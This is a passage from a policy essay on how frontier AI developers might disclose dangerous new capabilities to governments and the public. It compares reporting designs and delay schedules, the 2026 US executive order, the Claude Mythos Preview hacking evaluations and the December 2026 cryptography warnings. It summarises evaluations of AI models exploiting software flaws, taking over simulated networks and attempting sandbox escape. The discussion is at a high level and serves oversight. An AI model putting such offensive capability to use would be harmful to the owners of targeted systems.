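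With a single office, finders know where to report and companies deal with only one set of forms. O'Brien and colleagues would still divide the response among specialist agencies, since health officials know more about pathogens and CISA knows more about power grids. For some dangers, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers, no agency is clearly responsible, and the central office would have to track those itself.

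O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle more than one a week. Staff could probably sort reports at that rate but not repeat the tests behind them, so the office would depend on evaluators elsewhere in government.

They found no obvious agency to receive the report. The AI Safety Institute had AI expertise and belonged to a non-regulatory body, which might make companies less wary. CISA had the best links to defenders, the Department of Energy had classified testing facilities, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already received some reports under President Biden's 2023 order. That reporting had a weak legal basis because it relied on a power the government had previously used only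 for limited surveys of the defence industry.

### Different information for different recipients

Kolt and colleagues propose sending each kind of information to those who need it. Only the government would learn how a company builds its models, including its training methods and planned training runs. Evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards would go to the government, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society.

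Government officials who receive a report can ask the developer for more information or further tests. Other developers check whether their own models pose the same risk. The experts advise both groups, and need to know a relevant field, think like an attacker and keep secrets. To receive reports, a developer would have to contribute its own. This rule rewards participation, but a careless company that stayed out would miss the warnings it probably needed most.

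In their biology example, a company would tell only the government about a model's general skill at designing experiments, but would tell all three groups about evidence that the model could help someone make a controlled pathogen. Rivals would therefore learn about the danger without necessarily learning about an ability they might want to copy. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurred, because some information describes both how a company builds a model and how it makes the model safe.

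O'Brien's design is better at getting a warning to people who can fix the problem, while Kolt's is better at reaching developers whose own models may have the same capability. Kolt's also gives outsiders a way to challenge the government's judgement. Neither design makes the public a direct recipient.

### What the June 2026 order set up

Nobody has built either system in full. President Trump repealed the Biden order that had required some reports. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, replaced those reports with a voluntary arrangement for models that are good at hacking.

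Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. These partners get early access so they can strengthen important systems. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

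The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse resembles O'Brien's coordinator but handles flaws rather than capabilities, so it might learn about a flaw in a particular browser without learning that a new model can find such flaws cheaply. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* asked what expertise the Treasury had in this area, where CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology usually lead.

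Access gives the government more than a short notice would, because government experts can test the model themselves. But the order's tests cover only hacking, so they would not identify a model that was dangerous only in biology. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so a developer that kept a model for its own use, as Anthropic did with Model 2, would never reach the order's date for offering access.

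Early reactions were mixed. IAPS, a think tank, welcomed the classified tests and closer cooperation as foundations for managing later risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen thought defining a covered model would be the hardest part. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the basic structure but criticized the decision not to make it mandatory.

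The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer.

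CAISI is not a regulator, but it is part of the Commerce Department. A company might hesitate to send CAISI an uncertain test result if it thought another part of the department could use the result to block a release. A disclosure law could reduce this fear by forbidding officials to restrict a model based on a report alone.

### The withheld framework

The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported after a White House meeting with large technology companies that lower-cost open models would be exempt. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found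 that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out.

On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organizations wrote to the president asking for the framework's release. The signatories ranged from the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Public Citizen. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, requirements and basic procedures. They argued that secrecy would favour the largest companies and leave Congress trying to write AI laws without knowing what the administration was already doing.

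Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already filed a lawsuit, which Allen (2026) announced on 2 September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce the main documents despite an agreement with the group that month. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself, and withheld every page.

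The dispute is about the rules for reviewing models, and the coalition did not ask the government to publish what it learns about each one. Secrecy is much easier to justify for an individual finding than for the rules. Publishing the exact tests could help a developer train its model to pass them, or show an adversary what the government cannot detect. But a developer needs to know whether its model is covered, and Congress needs to know who decides that. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether they face a review.

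The secrecy also causes problems for foreign governments. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that wanted to prepare for a new capability would not know whether to expect a warning. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* adds that very few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

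### Government only, or the public too

The security case for confidential reporting is that it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers catch up. O'Brien and colleagues reason that defenders can stay ahead if attackers do not know about a capability or cannot get a model that has it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the government may want some ambiguity about frontier capabilities, at least while it works out a response. Companies may also report more freely in private because they worry about losing trade secrets and damaging their reputations.

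Adversaries and rivals could learn from a public notice that a capability is achievable. That knowledge can help researchers decide where to spend money, and it might encourage a foreign intelligence service to try to steal the model.

The harm a public notice does depends on how hard the capability is to reproduce. If someone finds that a simple technique makes models already on sale much more dangerous, a public notice could lead attackers to something they can use at once, so secrecy is sensible until developers have had a chance to respond. If the capability needs a new model that costs billions of dollars to train, the notice helps attackers much less. They would still have to steal the model or build their own, and most companies able to build one are already trying to.

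Recent practice also suggests that it is often safe to publish the bare fact that a model has a capability. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra before either model was generally available. Their decisions are imperfect evidence, because both companies had commercial reasons to advertise. It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic's announcement sped up Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3.

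The main objection to government-only reporting is Kokotajlo and Ball's worry about concentrated power. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate. The abuses it imagines depend on access to models or control over their release. A short report provides neither, though officials would learn from it which model to ask for.

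Confidential reporting can also fail when everyone is honest. An agency might misunderstand a report, or be too busy to act on it, and nobody outside would know to complain. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* warns that advanced models are exposing flaws faster than governments and infrastructure operators can respond. Sending reports to a few legislators and independent experts would help, but if those people were bound to secrecy, they could not tell a hospital or a teachers' union what to prepare for.

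The case against permanent secrecy seems stronger than the case against publicly disclosing that a capability exists. Attackers benefit mainly from methods and unfixed flaws, which a public notice can leave out, and most other people do not need those details. Security concerns do justify a delay, especially when a capability is easy to reproduce. CSET also sees strong reasons for eventual openness, because civil society could help respond and too much secrecy could make other countries suspicious.

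### Publishing after a delay

The obvious compromise is to tell the government immediately and the public after a fixed time. In the earlier example, the developer sends a provisional notice on 11 March, confirms it on 10 April and plans to release the model on 1 May. The table measures the delay from the confirmation and shows how much warning the public would get before open-weight models match the capability.

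| Delay | Public notice | Government's head start | Warning if open-weight models take 64 days | Warning if they take 6–7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 April | 30 days | 85 days | 205–235 days |
| 14 days | 24 April | 44 days | 71 days | 191–221 days |
| 30 days | 10 May | 60 days | 55 days | 175–205 days |
| 90 days | 9 July | 120 days | None, 5 days late | 115–145 days |

With a 14-day delay, the government has more than six weeks to prepare, and the public still learns of the capability a week before release. With a 30-day delay, customers would have the model for nine days before the notice appeared. With a 90-day delay, anyone might already be able to download an equally capable model. The delay should therefore end automatically when the company releases the model or another company releases one with the same capability. The fixed limit matters more for a model that stays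 inside the company, because there may be no release to end the delay.

Some repairs will take longer than two weeks, so someone needs the power to extend the delay. The developer should not have that power, because it could use security as an excuse to hide its progress from competitors. The agency that receives the report knows the danger best, but it might want to hide its own slow response. The SEC's rule on cyber incidents gives the decision to the attorney general, who is outside the SEC but part of the same administration. A judge would be more independent, though slower and less familiar with AI.

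A reasonable division of authority would let the receiving agency extend the delay once, by up to 30 days, if it could name a specific danger and the work under way to reduce it. Any longer extension would need a judge's approval. The agency would tell congressional leaders about every extension and publish the number each quarter, so outsiders could see whether extensions were becoming routine.

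An extension should depend on whether publishing the bare fact would make things worse, not on whether defenders have finished. Developing a vaccine or replacing the encryption in old equipment can take years, and a delay that lasted until everyone was safe might never end. Officials can often publish a warning while keeping the dangerous details secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December with the weaknesses they found in cryptography.

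## How much a report reveals

A warning that leaves out too much gives people little idea what to prepare for.

### Five levels of detail

Suppose a developer's unreleased model can break into the networks of small companies without human help. The table sets out what the developer could reveal. Each level includes everything in the levels above it.

| Level | What the report contains | Decisions it supports | What rivals and attackers learn |
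|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some threshold | One of the company's models has reached a threshold in its safety framework | An agency can ask for more | The company has advanced in one of a few fields |
| 2. Domain and threshold | The model can carry out whole attacks on small companies' networks | Small companies and their insurers can bring security work forward | The ability is achievable |
| 3. Scores and conditions | It took over a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, at $500 each, with no defenders present. The previous model never did | They can judge how urgent the work is and how much to spend | How far ahead the company is, and whether the model is worth stealing |
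| 4. Successes and failures | It usually got in through outdated remote-access software, and failed where logins needed a second step | IT staff can decide what to fix first | Which targets are weakest |
| 5. Method | The training data and tools that produced the ability | Other developers can check whether their own models could do the same | How to reproduce it |

The first level is of little use outside government, because a bank and a vaccine maker would not know which of them the report concerned. Kokotajlo and Ball's notice belongs at the second level, since readers could look up the threshold if they knew whose framework it came from. Giving them that information could undermine the anonymity of an anonymous report.

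Readers can use a score to estimate the cost of an attack. If each attempt costs $500 and six in ten succeed, a successful attack costs about $830 on average. Criminals could profit from attacking any company that would pay more than that to recover its files, including many that were once too small to be worth attacking. The test conditions matter as much as the score, because a company that monitors its network closely may be much safer than the simulated one.

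Examples are vivid but easy to misread. In the first weeks of using Claude Mythos Preview, several Anthropic staff claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Developers should make the same checks before publishing an example, and report failures alongside successes.

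Few people need to know the method behind a new capability to prepare for it. A dentist's office can add a second login step without knowing how anyone trained the model. The main exception is a simple technique that gives the same ability to models already on sale. The developers of those models would need to know the technique, but they could be told in confidence. A public notice should therefore normally include the domain, the scores, the conditions and any examples that do not point attackers to an unfixed weakness.

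### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 reached the fourth level, for a model the company did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model and an early-access programme for defenders. The company published a system card and a long technical post the same day. Staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

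Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in the technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They also tested it on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had built working attacks from these flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

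The system card gives the conditions of the Firefox test, which readers need to interpret Mythos Preview's 181 successes. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that confines malicious code. Overall, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could exploit four separate flaws and Opus 4.6 only one. The successes are therefore better evidence that Mythos Preview could exploit a flaw reliably than that it could attack Firefox in many ways.

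On CyberGym's test of known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, which on its own looks like ordinary progress. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that in April no public test of building attacks was hard enough for the model. On a suitable test that appeared later, Mythos Preview used 21 of 41 flaws to gain full control of the target program, and no other model did so with any of the flaws under the same set-up. A rule requiring only benchmark scores would have left much of the advance unreported, so developers need to be able to report examples when no available test is hard enough.

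The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked the claims independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks. The model also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. According to the system card, the model also failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox running up-to-date software. These failures were useful to security staff because they suggested that ordinary precautions still helped. AISI recommended regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging.

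Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet, and described the model's training only in general terms. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported an expansion in June. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

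Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, mentions reported unauthorized access involving an outside vendor that Anthropic had not named by late April.

Organizations that could fix their own code benefited quickly. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of the model, compared with 22 found with Opus 4.6 and fixed two Firefox versions earlier. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

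Open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, were slower. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. By 2 November they had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws of all kinds, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Defenders needed people to fix the flaws as well as warning of them, so a government that received such a notice might do the most good by paying for more maintainers. Anthropic had donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

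Organizations without access received only the public documents. Carlini and colleagues gave them advice that did not depend on the withheld details: to start using models already on sale to look for flaws, to install updates faster, and to plan for serious flaws in old software that nobody supports.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged governments to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk. Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials, and President Trump's order on testing models for hacking ability came eight weeks after the announcement. It is unclear how much the disclosure contributed to that order.

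Some security experts distrusted Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws, and called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and said only "trust us". Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting flaws. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and turning it into an attack are different skills. A report that mentioned only "cyber" ability would not distinguish them.

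Later data also weakened one of the original claims. In April, outside experts had checked 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among published flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, but the ratings came from Anthropic's records. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this comparison before it published those ratings.

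### Lessons from software flaws

Anthropic handled the flaws through coordinated disclosure, the security industry's usual practice. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and sets a deadline, traditionally 90 days. The finder publishes the flaw when the deadline passes, or some weeks after a fix if that comes sooner. The maintainer gets time to write a fix but can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

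These deadlines are getting shorter because models find flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports in January 2027. It allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress, and cuts the deadline to 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. After a fix is released, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so users have time to install the fix.

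A capability law could borrow fixed deadlines and the staged release of details from the disclosure of software flaws. Before Anthropic tells a maintainer about a flaw, its public ledger shows only a date and a hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document's contents, but anyone who later sees the document can recompute the hash to confirm that the document has not changed. Anthropic adds the severity once it has sent the report, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the deadline passes.

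A developer could use a hash in the same way for a capability. It would send the receiving office a hash of its full test record on the day it confirmed a result, and publish the record once secrecy was no longer needed. Outsiders could then check that the developer had not changed the record. The office would have to record when it received the hash. The dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records, and Garrity found that the company had updated the ledger only twice by September, in bulk. A hash also cannot show that a record is honest or complete. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files behind their hashes could be empty.

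An important limit of this comparison is that nobody can patch a capability. A fix removes a flaw from every computer that installs it, but a developer's safeguards apply only to its own model, not to other companies' models. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Secrecy about a capability therefore has no natural end, as it does for a flaw once people have installed the fix.

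Flaw reports and capability reports also need to reach different readers. A maintainer needs the exact details of a flaw to fix it, and hardly anyone else needs to know about it before it is fixed. A new capability may affect thousands of organizations, most of which need only a general description. Capability reports should therefore usually contain less detail than flaw reports and go to many more people.

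### Models used inside the company

Mythos Preview was announced, but a developer may not announce a model that it keeps inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular reports on models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same models. The reports would cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance.

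The table lists the four items in the capabilities category, with an assessment of how well each would help an outsider notice a new ability. It also includes two items from the usage category that could help.

| Item | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How the model is related to public ones | Which training it probably shares with them | Closely related models can differ in ability |
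| Scores on a few public tests relevant to AI research | A jump in programming or research skill | Misses biology, and the best models may be near the maximum score |
| Share of the computing for running models internally that goes to internal models | That staff find them increasingly useful | Does not show what for |
| How its abilities differ from those of public models | The new ability itself | The company chooses the wording |
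| Kinds of task it does | A kind of work that earlier models could not do | "Coding" can cover almost anything |
| How long it works without human direction | Longer tasks that it can complete reliably | May reflect a change in company policy |

The direct comparison with public models is the most useful, and Charnock and colleagues include it among the four items from all categories that developers should disclose first. But they ask only for a broad answer, which can reveal very little. Anthropic's August comparison of Model 2 with Mythos 5 showed the size of the improvement but not which new tasks the model could do. The question would work better if developers had to name any task that their internal model could do reliably and no public model could.

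Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The whole report would follow a similar schedule, but a significant change in how the company uses its models would also require a new one. Under the 90-day deadline alone, if the period had begun when Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview widely, the next report could have come as late as 25 May, almost seven weeks after the company voluntarily announced the model.

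The public would get a summary, with some details removed if necessary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get a fuller confidential version. Charnock and colleagues would let companies decide what goes in each version until the risks are better understood. A law should probably give companies less discretion, because they could otherwise report an embarrassing ability only in the confidential version.

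### Trade secrets

Companies reasonably worry that reports could expose their plans. Charnock and colleagues note that details about related models, or about how a company divides its computing power, could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. They suggest giving this information to regulators first and publishing it after a short delay, or publishing only a rough summary of the computing figures.

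"Mandatory Disclosure of Newly Observed AI Capabilities" argues that a company can report what a model does without revealing how to build it. Part of its support is what companies already publish. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies presumably volunteer what hurts them least to reveal. The Mythos Preview documents are more persuasive, because they give detailed results and examples without explaining how to build the model.

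A law could also limit the reasons for leaving information out of a report. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that developers publish system cards and remove only information that could endanger the public or the model's security. By that standard, commercial embarrassment would not justify leaving out a test score. But the proposal required a card only when a company deployed a model, so a capability law would have to apply the standard before deployment.

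### Help to attackers

Better models make some details more dangerous to disclose. A security fix shows roughly where the flaw was, and attackers can use that information against people who have not yet installed the fix. Carlini and colleagues report that writing such an attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Mythos Preview did it without help, starting from a public reference number and the change to the code. One complicated attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

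So far there is little sign that the published flaws have caused much harm. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Careful timing may have helped, but the flaws may also have been of little use to attackers.

Withholding details makes a report harder to check, as Schneier complained. The best remedy is to let an independent tester use the model and publish the results. AISI's figures gave outsiders a reason to believe that Mythos Preview was a real advance, without helping anyone break into a particular system.

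### Competitive pressure

News that something is possible can speed up rivals even if it contains no technical details. Suppose a rival is considering a $50 million project that would be worth $100 million if it worked. If the rival thinks the chance of success is 40%, the expected value is $40 million and the project is not worth starting. If a competitor's announcement raises that estimate to 80%, the expected value becomes $80 million and the rival goes ahead.

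This effect should be strongest for a surprising ability that takes a special project to develop. It was probably weaker for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which every large developer was already pursuing. Even so, the news could have encouraged a rival to test for the same skill or spend more on it.

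Charnock and colleagues worry more about figures showing that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research, since competitors might feel they had to do the same. They would share such figures only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. They consider the overall risk of a race minimal because transparency improves oversight, but better oversight is more a reason to accept the risk than evidence that it is small.

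Secrecy can create pressure too, because a company that knows only that its rival has unreleased models may overestimate them. If the developer plans to release a model, early disclosure gives competitors only a few weeks' or months' advantage, since they would soon have learned of the ability anyway. The developer gives up more by disclosing the abilities of a model it intends to keep to itself. For such a model, it could publish the domain and threshold promptly but delay the exact scores, which competitors could use to judge how far they had to go.

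## Whether the developer can stay anonymous

The more a report reveals about a model, the easier it is to guess who built it. In the TIME essay, Kokotajlo and Ball were willing to let the developer stay anonymous, but they did not discuss how long the anonymity would last or what the public would lose by it.

### Reasons to withhold the name

A developer named in a report could lose customers, or face lawsuits and hostile attention from politicians. Naming developers could also hurt the company that tests more thoroughly. Suppose company A tests its model thoroughly and reports that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, while company B never runs the test. A now looks more dangerous than B, even if B's model is just as capable. A developer that expected this would have a reason to test less, or to count an ambiguous result as the model failing the test. Anonymity weakens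 that reason, but it matters less for abilities that make a company look impressive, since companies usually announce those themselves.

The other concern is theft. A foreign intelligence service that knows which company has a rare ability can concentrate its effort there.

### Reasons to publish it

If the developer stays anonymous, outsiders cannot judge whether it reported on time or followed its own safety framework. They also have few ways to check the claim, because journalists do not know whose staff to interview and independent testers do not know which model to request.

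Customers and officials also need to know which developer's safeguards matter. If a developer reports that its model can break into small companies' networks, a cloud provider that hosts that developer's models may want to watch for misuse. If the report is anonymous, the provider would have to watch every developer's models or none.

### Anonymous to whom?

These arguments mostly concern hiding the developer's identity from the public. Hiding it from the government would be much more harmful, because officials could not repeat the test, help protect the model from theft, or tell whether two notices described the same model. Anyone could also send a hoax notice.

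As a middle option, a single office could know the developer's name and keep it from the rest of the government. This would suit a developer that trusted CAISI's testers but not the rest of the Commerce Department. The office would need legal authority to withhold the name from other officials, with an exception for emergencies.

### Why a small field makes anonymity fragile

Suppose an office announces that an unnamed developer has a model with a new ability. Only three companies could plausibly have built it. From what readers know of their earlier models, they put the chances at 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C. Then a clue appears. A suddenly restricts its own staff's access to a research model, which is four times as likely if A is the developer as it is if B or C is. The chance that it is A becomes

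(0.4 × 4) ÷ (0.4 × 4 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 1.6 ÷ 2.2 = 73%.

B falls to 18% and C to 9%. The table shows what happens as readers find more clues of the same strength, and how much better a larger group would hide the reporter. It assumes the clues are independent.

| Who the reporter could be | Before any clue | One clue | Two clues | Three clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, among three companies | 40% | 73% | 91% | 98% |
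| One of 20 equally likely companies | 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| One of 10,000 equally likely pilots | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

Clues to the developer's identity are easy to find. The notice has to describe the ability, and companies are known for different strengths. Staff talk to reporters. If B and C truthfully deny that the model is theirs, A is identified even if it says nothing, so the companies would have to agree in advance never to comment. When A releases the model, its system card will probably describe the same ability.

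Partial anonymity also shifts harm onto other companies. If the probability that A has the model is 73%, readers who guess A would be wrong 27% of the time, and readers would sometimes blame B or C for a model it did not have. A thief who divided its effort according to these odds would put 27% of it into attacking companies without the model, which would give A some protection but expose B and C to attacks.

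### The aviation comparison

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has kept the names of people who report mistakes and hazards in American aviation confidential since 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in around 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for details before returning the part of the form that carries the name. They keep no copy of that part, and they remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, but accidents and crimes are not protected.

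The most useful lesson for AI is to separate the body that receives reports from the one that enforces the rules. NASA cannot suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have less to fear from telling it the truth. An AI office without enforcement powers could offer developers similar reassurance. The limited protection from penalties would also suit AI, and is consistent with the idea that a company should be able to withdraw a mistaken notice without punishment.

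Removing names from reports would hide AI developers less well than it hides pilots. Thousands of pilots could report a confusing runway sign, but only a handful of companies could report the world's best hacking model. An AI office also could not discard the developer's name. The aviation system is voluntary and looks for patterns across many reports, so it rarely needs to return to one reporter months later. An AI office may need to follow up repeatedly on a single model, and if reporting were a legal duty, it would need a record of who had complied.

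### Pooling reports or delaying the name

An office could instead combine several reports into one summary, as California's law does with safety incidents. This would work poorly with few reports, since a summary of two reports from a pool of three companies would do little to hide who sent them. It would also shorten the warning. In the example of the model due for release on 1 May, if open-weight models took 64 days to match the capability, they would do so on 4 July, only four days after a quarterly summary on 30 June.

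The office would do better to publish the capability promptly and delay only the developer's name. It could announce the domain, the threshold and the number of developers that had reported the capability, then name them after 30 days or on release, whichever came first. This would give the developer time to improve its security and prepare an explanation, and the arrangement wouldn't depend on keeping the name secret for years. Publishing the number is useful because a capability that two companies have found separately is more likely to spread soon. But the number also helps people guess which developers reported. If two of three equally likely companies have the capability, each has a 67% chance of being one of them.

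### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Government agencies tried something close to an anonymous notice in December 2026. Much of the internet protects data with RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on mathematical problems that nobody is publicly known to be able to solve fast enough on an ordinary computer. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal standards, has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography.

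People were nervous before any official warning. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that RSA had been broken. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One described a theoretical quantum attack on two of those standards that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the standards' security. An internal research version of Claude had found the results.

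On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American "SI" (the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence) companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the companies or algorithms, and judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

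The NSA also issued a notice that day, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The notice urged operators of national security systems, such as classified networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a "significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two documents, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

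They are compatible when read carefully. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so a weakness can be serious for state secrets long before it endangers anyone's bank account. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, who drew much the same distinction between data that must stay secret for a long time and a short-lived login. But the agencies did not explain this to readers.

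Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly endorsed the government's advice. Intentionally or not, this placed the companies that had made the discoveries in a group of eight. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quoted Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as writing that the company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal".

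The developers stayed anonymous for about a day. On Thursday, the Financial Times connected the warning to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Readers already had good clues, because the agencies had referred to more than one American company with frontier models, and Monday's papers had shown that Anthropic was using an unreleased model to study cryptography.

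### What the experts made of it

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on Thursday that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. Its chief technology officer said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA".

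Other experts tried to work out which algorithm was at risk. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected their guesses:

- Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove. Valsorda inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
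- Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that P-256, one of those curves, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that, according to the Financial Times' sources, the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

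Valsorda's method has an obvious weakness. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that none of the listed algorithms is approved for national security systems and the NSA did not describe them as weakened. Still, the attempt shows that information withheld about an algorithm can leak in the same way as information withheld about a company.

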